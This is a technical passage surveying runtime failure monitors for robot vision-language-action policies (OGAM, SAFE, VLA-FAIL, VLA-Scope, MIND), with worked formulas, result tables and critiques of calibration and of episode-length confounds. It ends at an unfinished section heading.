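*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to decide when to stop a robot. The method, Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring, compares the attention in a running rollout with that in a successful one. It sets its thresholds without examples of failure.

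Each time the policy computes a movement, OGAM uses gradients, as in the heat maps described earlier, to weight the policy's attention to each image patch by its effect on the predicted action. It scales the weighted values to sum to one and uses object masks to add up the attention on each object. If a mask covers half of a patch, the object receives half of that patch's attention.

Objects differ between tasks, so OGAM sorts them by their role in the instruction. It has four channels: the objects named in the instruction, the other object that receives the most attention, all remaining objects, and the gripper. For "put the bowl on the plate", suppose the bowl and plate together receive 0.49 of the attention, the stove 0.16, all other objects 0.04, the gripper 0.09, and the background the rest. OGAM takes square roots so that one large share doesn't dominate, which gives channel values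 of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3.

These channels have the same meaning in every task, but they leave out some useful information. The first channel combines the bowl and the plate, so it doesn't record which of them the policy attended to first.

### Aligning a fast run with a slow one

Two successful rollouts can go through the same stages at different speeds, so comparing them second by second would make a slow success look wrong. OGAM uses dynamic time warping, which can match one moment in a rollout with several moments in another, as long as the moments stay in order.

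With eᵢ for the running rollout's channels at sample *i* and bⱼ for the reference's channels at sample *j*, the local cost c(i, j) is the sum of the absolute differences over the four channels. The lowest total cost of aligning the first *i* samples with the first *j* is

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)}

OGAM computes two scores from these costs. If the reference has M samples and the rollout has reached sample *k*, they are

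on-track(k) = minⱼ D(k, j) / (k + j)

completion(k) = minᵢ≤ₖ D(i, M) / (i + M)

The on-track score is low if the whole rollout so far resembles some opening part of the reference. The completion score is low if some opening part of the rollout resembles the whole reference.

For example, suppose we use only the channel for named objects, and the reference is 0.2, 0.6, 0.8. A slow success with 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 has an alignment cost of zero, because its first two samples both match the reference's first. A run with 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 has the following alignment costs.

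| Run | Reference 0.2 | Reference 0.6 | Reference 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The on-track score is the lowest value in the last row, 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. It is low because the run still looks much like the start of the reference. The completion score is the lowest value in the last column, 1.2 / 6 = 0.20. Only the completion score clearly shows that the rise in attention to the named objects never happened.

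### When the monitor stops the robot

At each moment, OGAM subtracts the average for successful rollouts of the same task from each of its two scores, then divides by the spread among those rollouts. It stops the robot if either adjusted score stays above a threshold *q* for three seconds. It ignores the first two seconds because attention is often diffuse then, so the earliest it can stop the robot is at five seconds.

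To choose *q*, Darwish and colleagues find the highest level that each successful rollout exceeds for a full three seconds, then apply the conformal ranking rule to these levels with a target of 5% false stops. Each success is left out of the averages used to score it but still helps to score the others, so the usual finite-sample guarantee does not hold, as they acknowledge. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that is also calibrated on successes alone but has a formal false-alarm guarantee.

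### New instructions and reworded ones

Darwish and colleagues tested OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and UniVLA, a VLA model that works with learned abstract actions. They generated 87 new instructions for one scene of LIBERO's Goal suite by combining its objects with phrases such as "put … on …". A language model labeled 24 of them as feasible, and human reviewers agreed with 85% of all its labels.

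None of the four policies completed any of the 24. In 43 of the 87 rollouts, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted one of its training tasks instead. Some of these substitutions were hazardous. For example, when told to "put the rack in the stove", it left the stove switched on.

The published stopping rates come from a different test, in which the policies received 13 paraphrases of each of the suite's ten original instructions. The monitor had a successful reference run for each of these tasks.

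| Policy | Successful paraphrases | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median stop in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 63 of 130 | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 115 of 130 | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 105 of 130 | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 119 of 130 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

OGAM stopped 87–100% of failures, at median times of about 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second episode. In one failed rollout, attention moved away from the bowl and drawer to the plate, and the monitor stopped the robot at five seconds. Most of the failures it missed were near misses, in which the policy attended to the right object but failed to grasp or place it properly. Some false stops occurred because attention moved to the target a second earlier than in the reference.

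The rates for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are imprecise because these policies rarely failed. For 13 stops in 15 failures, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 96%.

The false-stop rates of 3–5% are little evidence of the signal's quality, because the calibration almost guarantees them. Darwish and colleagues tested each of OpenVLA's 63 successes against a threshold set at the 60th smallest score among the other 62. The three highest-scoring successes will normally exceed their thresholds whatever the scores measure, and the monitor did stop three. The same calculation gives five false stops for each of the other three policies, and the actual numbers were five, three and five.

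The new instructions are a weak test of the monitor too. Darwish and colleagues report that it rejected every case for OpenVLA, but no rollout succeeded, so a monitor that rejected everything would have done equally well. The researchers had no successful references for these instructions. A deployed version would use a language model to find the most similar known task, and the paraphrase test doesn't show how well a reference from a different task would work.

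### Ablations and rival signals

Darwish and colleagues also removed parts of the monitor and replaced attention with other signals, keeping false stops at 3–5%. The table gives the percentage of failures stopped.

| Monitor | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAM | 87 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| On-track score only | 63 | 67 | 96 | 100 |
| Completion score only | 72 | 67 | 72 | 100 |
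| Named-object channel only | 66 | 60 | 88 | 100 |
| No time warping | 69 | 73 | 60 | 100 |
| Split calibration | 85 | 76 | 84 | 100 |
| Movements instead of attention | 72 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Consistency of successive chunks | – | 93 | 88 | 82 |
| Probe trained on failures | 73 | 100 | 80 | 82 |

The most informative comparison is with a version that applies the same time warping and stopping rule to the robot's actions instead of its attention. This version stopped one more failure than OGAM on UniVLA and one fewer on OpenVLA-OFT, and it did equally well on π0.5. OGAM had a clear advantage only on OpenVLA, where it stopped about ten more of the 67 failures. Much of OGAM's performance therefore seems to come from comparing a rollout with a successful one while allowing for differences in speed, rather than from attention itself.

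For policies that output actions in chunks, checking whether successive chunks agree is also competitive and needs no object masks or gradients. The trained probe follows *SAFE* (2025), covered in the next section. The probe stopped every OpenVLA-OFT failure, but at a median of 12.8 seconds instead of 9.6.

Split calibration restores the conformal guarantee by computing the averages and spread from a third of the successful runs and setting the threshold from the rest. Average detection fell by 11 percentage points for OpenVLA-OFT and 12 for UniVLA. Results varied widely between random splits because only 38 to 75 successful runs were left to set each threshold.

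The guarantee does not cover new conditions, where a threshold can transfer badly. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) flagged time steps based on how much a policy's predicted actions disagreed across different wordings of an instruction. A threshold that should have flagged 10% of time steps flagged 39% when they moved it from one LIBERO suite to another.

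### Whether completion measures more than lateness

The completion score is defined as the lowest value so far in a rollout, so it can only stay the same or fall. The monitor therefore raises a completion alarm when a rollout has progressed less than successful ones usually have by that time.

In the earlier example, a successful run of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 has completion scores of 0.25, 0.04 and 0. A run that stalls at 0.2 has scores of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.17. The scores differ by the second sample, before the successful run has finished, so the monitor can detect a problem earlier than a time limit would. But the slow successful run also scores 0.25 and 0.20 at its first two samples, so the monitor can't distinguish it from the stalled run until it moves on. The completion score therefore measures how late a run is, based on its progress through a sequence of attention as well as on time.

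Every failed rollout in these recordings runs for the full 20 seconds, while successful ones end when the robot completes the task. A plain timer set just below 20 seconds would therefore stop every failure and almost no successes. OGAM's high detection rate is impressive only if OGAM stops failures much earlier than a timer with the same false-stop rate. Darwish and colleagues do not report that comparison.

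The experiments of Li and colleagues give a rough idea of what a timer could do. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, successful OpenVLA-OFT rollouts took a median of 13 chunks of eight movements, or about ten seconds at the speed of the OGAM tests. If the Goal tasks take a similar time, about half of the successful rollouts would be over by the time OGAM typically stops a failing one from OpenVLA or UniVLA. A timer would have to wait longer to avoid stopping the slower successful rollouts, but perhaps not much longer. OGAM's median stopping time of five seconds for π0.5 is much harder to explain by lateness, although it comes from only 11 failures.

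The on-track score is better evidence that attention itself contains a warning, since a rollout can wait at any stage without raising the score. Used alone, it stopped 87 of the 118 failures across the four policies, while both scores together stopped 106. Nearly all of the difference comes from OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, and lateness could explain much of it.

Duration has misled evaluations of other detectors. When Li and colleagues scored whole rollouts, the number of chunks alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000, and so did the consistency of successive chunks. Over the first five chunks, which every rollout reached, consistency scored only 0.629, with a confidence interval that included 0.5. That test had only 14 failures, so it could easily have missed a modest signal. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) reports a similar effect in recorded demonstrations.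 The length of the arm's path identified defective recordings perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.500 when the researchers cut all recordings to the same duration.

OGAM avoids the crudest form of this error by comparing scores at the same time in each rollout. But many successful rollouts end before the later seconds, and the paper doesn't explain how the averages treat them. Li and colleagues suggest comparing only the rollouts still running at each moment. When they did this in a test with 51 failures, disagreement between paraphrases had an AUROC of about 0.6 from the first chunk. Chunk consistency was at chance early on, but by about the twelfth chunk it was among the signals that reached 0.70 to 0.79. The same comparison could be made for OGAM using only the existing recordings.

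### Fixed positions and recorded rollouts

In the OGAM tests, every run of a task began with the same objects in the same places, and only the wording of the instruction changed. Most of the failures may therefore be the kind that is easiest to detect from attention, in which the policy misunderstands the instruction and turns to the wrong object.

Moving an object could cause a different kind of failure, such as reaching for the object's old position, which Zhang and colleagues found in π0.5. If attention stays on the correct object while the arm goes elsewhere, OGAM might miss the failure, as it did with most of the near misses. Different positions would also make successful rollouts more varied, so the threshold might have to rise.

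Darwish and colleagues worked out the stopping times from recordings, without stopping a robot during a rollout. This is a fair way to find out when the alarm would sound, since a stop can't affect what happened before it. But it doesn't show whether a sudden stop is safe, for example while the arm is holding a bottle, or whether a robot can compute the gradients quickly enough.

Most of the tests also used perfect object masks from the simulator. With masks from image-segmentation software, detection fell by at most five percentage points, as long as the gripper's mask still came from the simulator. When the software also tracked the gripper, it sometimes included the arm in the gripper's mask, and detection fell to 76% for OpenVLA and 84% for UniVLA.

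### Other monitors based on attention

Darwish and colleagues name *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (Jeong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) as the closest earlier work on monitoring attention heads. In that study, a robot uses a VLA model called NaVILA to follow spoken-style directions through a building. Jeong and colleagues looked for heads whose attention moves through the instruction as the robot advances along its route. From more than a thousand heads, they selected three whose attention also differed most between normal and mistaken parts of a route.

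The monitor divides the average entropy of these heads by its average over the previous ten steps and raises an alarm if the ratio stays above a threshold for nine steps in a row. In buildings from the training data, it detected 44.6% of the episodes in which the robot left its route, with false alarms in 11.7% of normal episodes. In new buildings, the rates were 41.9% and 9.6%. A simple rule that detects when the robot has stopped making progress detected 29.6% of these episodes in new buildings, with a false alarm rate of 5.9%.

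These rates can't be compared directly with OGAM's because the robots, tasks and definitions of failure differ. Unlike OGAM, Jeong and colleagues' method uses neither object masks nor a successful reference for each task, but it does need labelled deviations to choose the attention heads and settings.

Episode length may matter here as well. Jeong and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sudden spread of attention, but their threshold is 0.95. If entropy doesn't change at all, the ratio is 1, and the alarm sounds after nine steps. The monitor therefore responds when attention doesn't become more focused for a while, and this has more chances to happen in longer episodes. Comparing episodes of equal length would show how much episode length matters.

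Attention can also guide a robot without stopping it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Xu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide how many movements of a chunk to carry out before the policy processes a new image. In π0.5, attention to the image and instruction usually becomes more diffuse for movements further into the future. On recorded demonstrations, the entropy of this attention had a rank correlation of 0.432 with the error of the predicted movement. Some relationship remained after the paper corrected for a movement's place in the chunk, so it doesn't arise only because later movements are harder to predict.

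The method ends the chunk early once entropy settles at 95% or more of its maximum. This improved average success for π0.5 and X-VLA in simulation and on real tasks. A false alarm only adds one extra run of the policy, so a signal too weak to justify stopping the robot can still be useful for shortening chunks.

Park and colleagues use attention to avoid collisions. At every step, their system treats the object that receives the most attention relative to its size as the target and all other objects as obstacles, then adjusts the movement to keep the gripper clear of them. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds. On Goal tasks with a moving obstacle, π0.5 completed 63.5% of rollouts without a collision, compared with 9.5% when the system had only the obstacle's starting position. The difference reflects both the use of attention and the tracking of objects as they move, so it doesn't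 show how much attention contributed.

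## Detecting unfamiliar states and failures from dense activations

The attention monitor reduces each moment of a rollout to four numbers. A detector can instead use a whole activation vector, often a thousand or more numbers from the policy's last layer. *SAFE* trains a detector to recognise failure from recordings of earlier rollouts, each labelled as a success or a failure. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) needs no recorded failures. It measures how far the activations are from those on the policy's fine-tuning data, which can show that a state is novel but not that the policy is failing.

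### The failure zone

*SAFE* first plots the last-layer activations of π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map without using labels. Failed rollouts from different tasks fell in the same region, which the paper calls the failure zone. In one example, the activations entered this zone when the robot dropped a pot.

This may be because π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO produce similar camera images in every task. Its movements usually become unstable, and the arm moves into odd positions and out of view. The activations would then be similar even if the policy had no general representation of failure. OpenVLA tends to freeze or shake in place when it fails, and its failures form many small clusters instead of one zone. On a real Franka arm, where failures were more varied, the map did not clearly separate π0-FAST's failures from its successes.

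### A detector trained on outcomes

SAFE needs one label per rollout and no record of when the robot went wrong. At each step, it combines the last-layer activations into one vector eₜ, for example by averaging the tokens or taking the last one. The team tried two small networks on these vectors. The first is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each step separately. Its output g(eₜ) passes through a sigmoid σ, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running sum

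sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Training pushes this sum towards *t* in failed rollouts and towards zero in successful ones. The second network is an LSTM, a recurrent network that stores information from earlier steps, and it directly outputs a score between 0 and 1.

If the sigmoid gives 0.1 for three normal steps and 0.8 for two steps after a missed grasp, the MLP's score is the running total: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.9. This total can never fall, so it stays high even if the robot recovers, whereas the LSTM's score can come down. Either network adds less than a millisecond to each run of the policy.

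Because the sum also grows in successful rollouts, a fixed threshold would be too high early on or too low later. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that changes over time:

δₜ = μₜ + hₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful calibration rollouts at step *t*, and hₜ is a margin set by conformal calibration. If μ₄ is 0.4 and h₄ is 0.5, the score of 1.1 at the fourth step exceeds the threshold of 0.9 and triggers the alarm. The usual conformal guarantee applies to the whole curve.

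### Seen and unseen tasks

For LIBERO-10, the team recorded 50 rollouts of each of the ten tasks and held out three tasks. They also used SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark that imitates real-robot recordings, and a Franka arm on 13 tasks, three held out. On LIBERO, they cut every rollout to the length of the shortest one for that task, because elapsed time would otherwise have identified every failure.

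The table gives the AUROC on unseen tasks. The first three rows use activations and the others use only the policy's outputs.

| Signal | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Nearest recorded activations | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
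| Least likely action token | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – | 0.49 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | – |
| Agreement of successive chunks | – | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Activations usually contain more information about failure than outputs do, although sampling ten actions worked slightly better for π0 on LIBERO. SAFE's networks contribute less to detection than the activations they take as input, as the row for nearest recorded activations shows. That method needs no training and only checks whether an activation is closer to recorded failures than to recorded successes. In simulation, SAFE's MLP beats it by four points on average, but by only one point without SimplerEnv, which has one unseen task per robot.

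"Unseen" here means the detector had no rollouts of the task. The LIBERO policies had been fine-tuned on the whole benchmark, including the three held-out tasks. The Franka test is harder because the policy had not been fine-tuned on any of its 13 tasks. The MLP detector transferred poorly there, with its AUROC falling from 0.87 on the ten seen tasks to 0.64 on the three unseen ones.

With a target false-alarm rate of 15%, the MLP also flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first step, before the robot had done anything wrong. The starting scene may indicate that this particular attempt will be difficult, or the detector may only be recognising a task that the policy often fails. If the AUROC pools rollouts from different tasks, recognising difficult tasks is enough to raise it, and a separate AUROC for each task would be more informative.

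FAIL-Detect, an earlier comparison on single-task policies, found that learned models of normal data worked best. These models give a high score to anything unlike the successful rollouts. *SAFE* adapted FAIL-Detect's two best methods to use failures as well, and both did worse on unseen tasks. In simulation, the AUROC of the better one, LogpZO, fell from 0.80 to 0.71, while that of SAFE's MLP fell from 0.81 to 0.78.

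### Distance from the training data

Seligmann and colleagues use the action expert's last-layer activations at each position in the chunk. They run the first flow-matching step with the same starting noise every time, so only the observation can change the result.

For each token position *s*, they compute the average activation μₛ over the fine-tuning data and the covariance matrix Σₛ, which describes how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation xₛ is

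dₛ = (xₛ − μₛ)ᵀ Σₛ⁻¹ (xₛ − μₛ)

The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. The monitor's score is the largest dₛ over all token positions, so one unusual token is enough to raise an alarm.

In two dimensions, suppose the average is (0, 0), the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.04, and the two are uncorrelated. The formula becomes

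d = x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.04

The point (0, 0.8) scores 0.64/0.04 = 16, while (3, 0) scores only 9/4 = 2.25 despite being farther from the origin. The first coordinate might represent the gripper's position over the table, which differs widely between demonstrations, and the second might represent the tilt of a block in the gripper, which hardly ever changes. In that case, a moderate tilt is a much clearer sign of trouble than an unusual position.

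The distance can also detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. If both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, they normally rise and fall together. The point (2, 2) scores about 4.2 and the point (0.7, −0.7) about 9.8, although both values in the second point are well within the normal range for their coordinates.

Separate statistics for each token position matter because tokens for early and late movements have different typical activations. If the first token's activation is usually near −1 and the last token's is near +1, a first token at +1 is unusual, but it would look normal in statistics pooled across positions. When Seligmann and colleagues pooled the statistics, the monitor became less accurate on nearly every real-robot task.

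### Disagreement between successive plans

Their second detector, action chunk consistency (ACC), compares successive action plans instead of using activations. The robot carries out only the first part of each chunk, so the rest of the old chunk and the start of the new one are two plans for the same moments. ACC takes the average difference between them in each of the gripper's three position coordinates, divides it by the range the new plan covers in that coordinate, and averages the three results. A difference of 3 centimetres counts as 0.5 if the new plan covers 6 centimetres, but only 0.1 if it covers 30, because the same error matters more in a small, precise movement.

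A policy may change its plan once for good reasons, so ACC smooths its score by weighting the previous score by 0.9 and the new value by 0.1. From a score of zero, one disagreement of 0.5 raises the score to 0.05, and ten in a row raise it to about 0.33. The complete monitor raises an alarm if either ACC or the Mahalanobis distance exceeds its threshold.

Sentinel, an earlier monitor, also compares overlapping plans. Its action test, STAC, samples many chunks at every step (256 in the original work) and compares their distributions. Sentinel also uses a separate vision-language model to check from video whether the task is progressing. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combines the novelty of the encoded observation with the entropy of many sampled chunks, which is high when the samples differ. Sampling many chunks slows a large policy. In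 the *SAFE* tests, drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. VLA-FAIL increased π0.5's running time from 77 to 78 milliseconds.

### Results on the robot and in simulation

Seligmann and colleagues tested π0.5 and X-VLA on six tasks with a real arm, using familiar layouts and altered ones in which the robot could still complete the task. Every rollout ran for the full time even after a success, so its length did not depend on the outcome.

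The scores in the table are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches. Random guessing would score about the failure rate instead of 0.5, so the table includes that rate. The results are for π0.5, and the last two columns use 32 sampled chunks per step.

| Task | Failure rate | Mahalanobis distance | ACC | Both | STAC | FIPER's entropy |
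|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two small blocks | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Put red cubes in a drawer | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Stack cups | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Toy kitchen, several steps | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Stack T-shaped pieces | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Put a named cup in a mixer | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

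The paper concludes that only the combination of ACC and the distance works well across tasks. The table doesn't support this for π0.5, since ACC alone averages 0.83 and the combination 0.77. In the kitchen, the distance is only slightly better than guessing and makes the combination much worse than ACC alone.

The distance is more useful for X-VLA, mainly because it makes warnings earlier. On the real arm, ACC and the combination are equally accurate, both averaging 0.94. On LIBERO-Plus, ACC is slightly more accurate, at 0.96 against 0.94, but the combination is faster. Speed is measured as the share of a failed rollout that passes before the alarm, averaged over different levels of precision, with a missed failure counted as the whole rollout. This share is 0.27 for ACC and 0.18 for the combination. For π0.5, the corresponding values are 0.46 and 0.47, so adding activations does not make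 detection faster.

The table also understates what Sentinel and FIPER can do. It reports results for their action signals with 32 samples and leaves out Sentinel's video check and FIPER's measure of novelty. A fair comparison of the complete monitors would include these parts and their running time.

### Stalled progress as a warning

A detector can also look for one particular quantity in the activations. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on π0.5's activations, averaged over all tokens, to predict the share of a demonstration that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They fitted the probe only to normal demonstrations, and it reached an R² of 0.95 at the first layer of the language model.

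The monitor compares the probe's output τ̂ with what the clock predicts:

V(t) = τ̂(t) − (1 − t/T)

Here T is the usual time for the task. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10 seconds. If the arm is stuck and the probe's estimate of the fraction remaining is still 0.8, V is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Five seconds later, if the estimate hasn't changed, V is 0.55. The monitor raises an alarm once V exceeds a threshold.

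Bhardwaj and colleagues created OOD states by adding noise, colour shifts, blur or an obstruction to the camera images partway through simulated rollouts. The table gives the AUROC for separating disturbed from normal conditions, for single steps and for whole episodes.

| Detector | Unseen tasks, steps | Unseen tasks, episodes | Unseen disturbances, steps | Unseen disturbances, episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
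| Progress probe | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| SAFE, MLP | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.86 | 0.72 | – | – |

SAFE's MLP transfers better to new tasks than the progress probe, which requires normal rollouts of each new task to estimate T. The probe transfers better to new kinds of disturbance and requires no examples of disturbances for training.

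Part of the probe's success may come from elapsed time, as with the attention monitor's completion score. V would rise steadily even if the probe's output stayed constant, and disturbed episodes probably last longer because the robot often gets stuck. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of progress mixes elapsed time with actual task completion.

The probe's output also barely changed when the researchers edited the instruction to name a different fruit. In ten episodes with an edited instruction, the policy tried to pick up the original fruit every time. The monitor would probably have shown normal progress while the robot did the wrong task. A second probe, trained at a later layer with altered instructions, did respond to the change, but its R² on normal data was only 0.33.

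### Strange scenes that succeed and familiar scenes that fail

Suppose a robot successfully stacks blocks of a colour that was not in its training data. The Mahalanobis distance is still likely to rise, because it compares the activations only with those from the demonstrations. SAFE can learn to ignore the colour, but only if its training rollouts include successes under similar changes. ACC should stay low as long as successive plans are consistent.

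In the LIBERO-Plus tests, Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, using successful rollouts from the altered scenes. For π0.5, their published scores imply that the distance gave false alarms in 4 to 6% of successes, depending on the suite, but caught only 20 to 44% of failures. ACC caught 58 to 93% of failures, with false alarms in 4 to 10% of successes. The distance threshold had to be high to avoid false alarms in unfamiliar scenes that the robot handled, so most failures stayed below it.

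If the gripper closes just beside the block in a familiar scene, the image still resembles the demonstrations, so the distance may stay low until the block falls over or the arm moves somewhere unusual. Seligmann and colleagues show real rollouts in which the distance missed a failure for this reason, but ACC caught it because the policy kept changing its plan. When the policy instead repeated a failed action, its plans were consistent, so ACC missed the failure and the distance caught it. Both detectors can miss a robot that stops or doesn't follow its instruction without moving erratically.

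SAFE has an advantage in familiar scenes because its training includes failures in them. Its LIBERO results mostly measure its performance in such scenes, since the policies had been fine-tuned on them. In the examples, it raised alarms after missed grasps in tasks that were new to the detector. It did badly on rollouts that looked fine until time ran out. Human annotators also didn't recognise these as failures until the end.

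Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, give the clearest count of how often a policy succeeds in unfamiliar scenes. They ran OpenVLA 1,400 times on LIBERO's Spatial suite with changes to the camera, lighting, background, layout, instruction, image noise or the robot's starting position. A classifier that used only the first image and the instruction distinguished altered from original scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. But the policy succeeded in 751 of the altered rollouts, so warning of failure in every altered scene would have raised a false alarm more than half the time.

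VLA-Scope therefore adds a second stage that predicts failure. It combines the kind of change, 14 statistics on the robot's movements and the average of the last-layer activations since the tenth step. After 60 movements, its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.85, compared with 0.79 without the activations. The difference is a useful measure of what internal signals add to watching actions, though the predictor that scored 0.79 also used the kind of change. Some kinds are much harder for OpenVLA than others, so the kind alone helps predict the outcome.

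The complete system would perform worse than 0.85 suggests, because Zhu and colleagues measured the second stage on all altered rollouts. In normal use, the second stage runs only if the first classifies the scene as unfamiliar. The first stage missed 39% of layout changes, so those rollouts would get no failure score. Failures in familiar scenes would also get no score, unless the first stage misclassified those scenes as unfamiliar.

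### Thresholds in new conditions

An alarm threshold can raise too many false alarms even when the score still separates failures from successes. *SAFE* calibrated its thresholds on seen tasks and applied them to unseen ones, a case the conformal guarantee does not cover, and false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

A small calibration set can make a detector miss most failures or raise too many false alarms. On the real arm, Seligmann and colleagues used 20 successful rollouts per task and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, so the conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores. One success with an unusually high score can then set the threshold too high for the alarm to go off often. For π0.5, the distance detected 3% of failures in the block task and 1% in the kitchen. In the drawer task, the combined monitor gave false alarms in 33% of successes.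 Two detectors with a 5% target each should give a combined rate of at most about 10%, so the calibration rollouts for this task were probably not typical.

According to Zhu and colleagues, SAFE-CAST, a later version of SAFE, adds visual and language contrast sets to training and calibration to prepare the detector and its threshold for new conditions. A contrast set usually consists of examples with small, deliberate changes, such as a different background or one changed word in the instruction. Adding these sets could keep false alarms near the target rate for the kinds of change they include, but a threshold that tolerates more variation among successes may also miss more failures, as the Mahalanobis distance did on LIBERO-Plus.

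## Detecting and explaining failures with named sparse features

The monitors described so far detect that a rollout is going wrong but don't identify what is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues at the University of New Hampshire built MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), a monitor that does both with the same signals. MIND trains an SAE on a policy's activations and gives some of the features names, such as "bowl grasped". The alarm depends only on the named features, so when it goes off, the monitor can list the ones that contributed most.

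MIND was tested in simulation on OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA 2.0, which has a four-billion-parameter backbone and a separate action expert. A fine-tuned π0.5 also ran on a Franka arm with a robotic hand.

### Names that have to hold on new episodes

The SAE processes each token separately. Its dictionary has four times as many features as the layer has coordinates, or 16,384 for layer 20 of OpenVLA. About 50 are active at each token.

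Before examining any features, Ahmed and colleagues fixed a list of concepts. State concepts describe the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator supplies each concept's correct value at every frame, and a program looks for features that match. Precision is the share of a feature's firings at which the concept is true. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences at which the feature fires. A feature can be named after a concept if it has precision of at least 0.9 and recall of at least 0.05 for that concept, and has fired at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall.

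Suppose a feature fires on 200 frames and the gripper is about to close on 190 of them, giving a precision of 0.95. If the gripper is about to close on 1,000 frames in total, the recall is 0.19. With these scores, the feature can be named "gripper closing next".

The name then has to pass the same thresholds on episodes that were not used to choose it, with the feature firing in at least five episodes and no more than half of its firings in any one. For OpenVLA, the program chose names using nine tasks of a LIBERO suite at 12 of their 20 starting states, then tested them on the other eight starting states and on a tenth task. This is a much stricter test than watching the episodes in which a feature is most active.

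Because the thresholds require high precision but allow low recall, an active feature is good evidence that its concept is true, while an inactive one is only weak evidence that it is false. The feature in the example is off in 81% of the frames in which the gripper is about to close.

### Neurons, random directions and an untrained network

On each OpenVLA suite, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names at unseen starting states. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to feed-forward neurons, single activation coordinates and random directions, and none kept a name.

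They also trained an SAE on a copy of OpenVLA with untrained parameters. In that SAE, 84% of the features were unused, and none of the others received a name that held up. This control is an advance over Jin and colleagues' event scores, which lacked one. An untrained network can still contain information about the scene, however. In an untrained copy of π0.5, linear probes on the backbone detected the concepts of a real-robot task with a median AUROC of 0.87, because the backbone receives the image and the joint positions. Probes on the action expert performed at chance.

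The SAE's advantage is smaller in policies with an action expert. The table gives the number of concepts with at least one name that held on new episodes. LingBot-VLA had 74 concepts per task.

| Candidates | LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | π0.5, four LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 37–39 | 16–23 | 42–53 |
| Single coordinates | 22–29 | 12–14 | 13–16 |
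| Random directions | 14 | 12 | 8–11 |

Much of an action expert's activation follows the movement it is producing, so even random directions can match some concepts. A feature name such as "moving up" is therefore weaker evidence for the SAE there than in OpenVLA. The SAE also has more features than the activation has coordinates, which gives it more chances to find a match. Its lead is clearest for state concepts. In the pot task, SAE features matched nine or ten of them, while single coordinates matched four.

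The names are fairly reproducible. Two OpenVLA dictionaries trained from different random starting points shared 81 to 83% of their named features, and 73% had the same name in both.

### Clamping and the reversed sign

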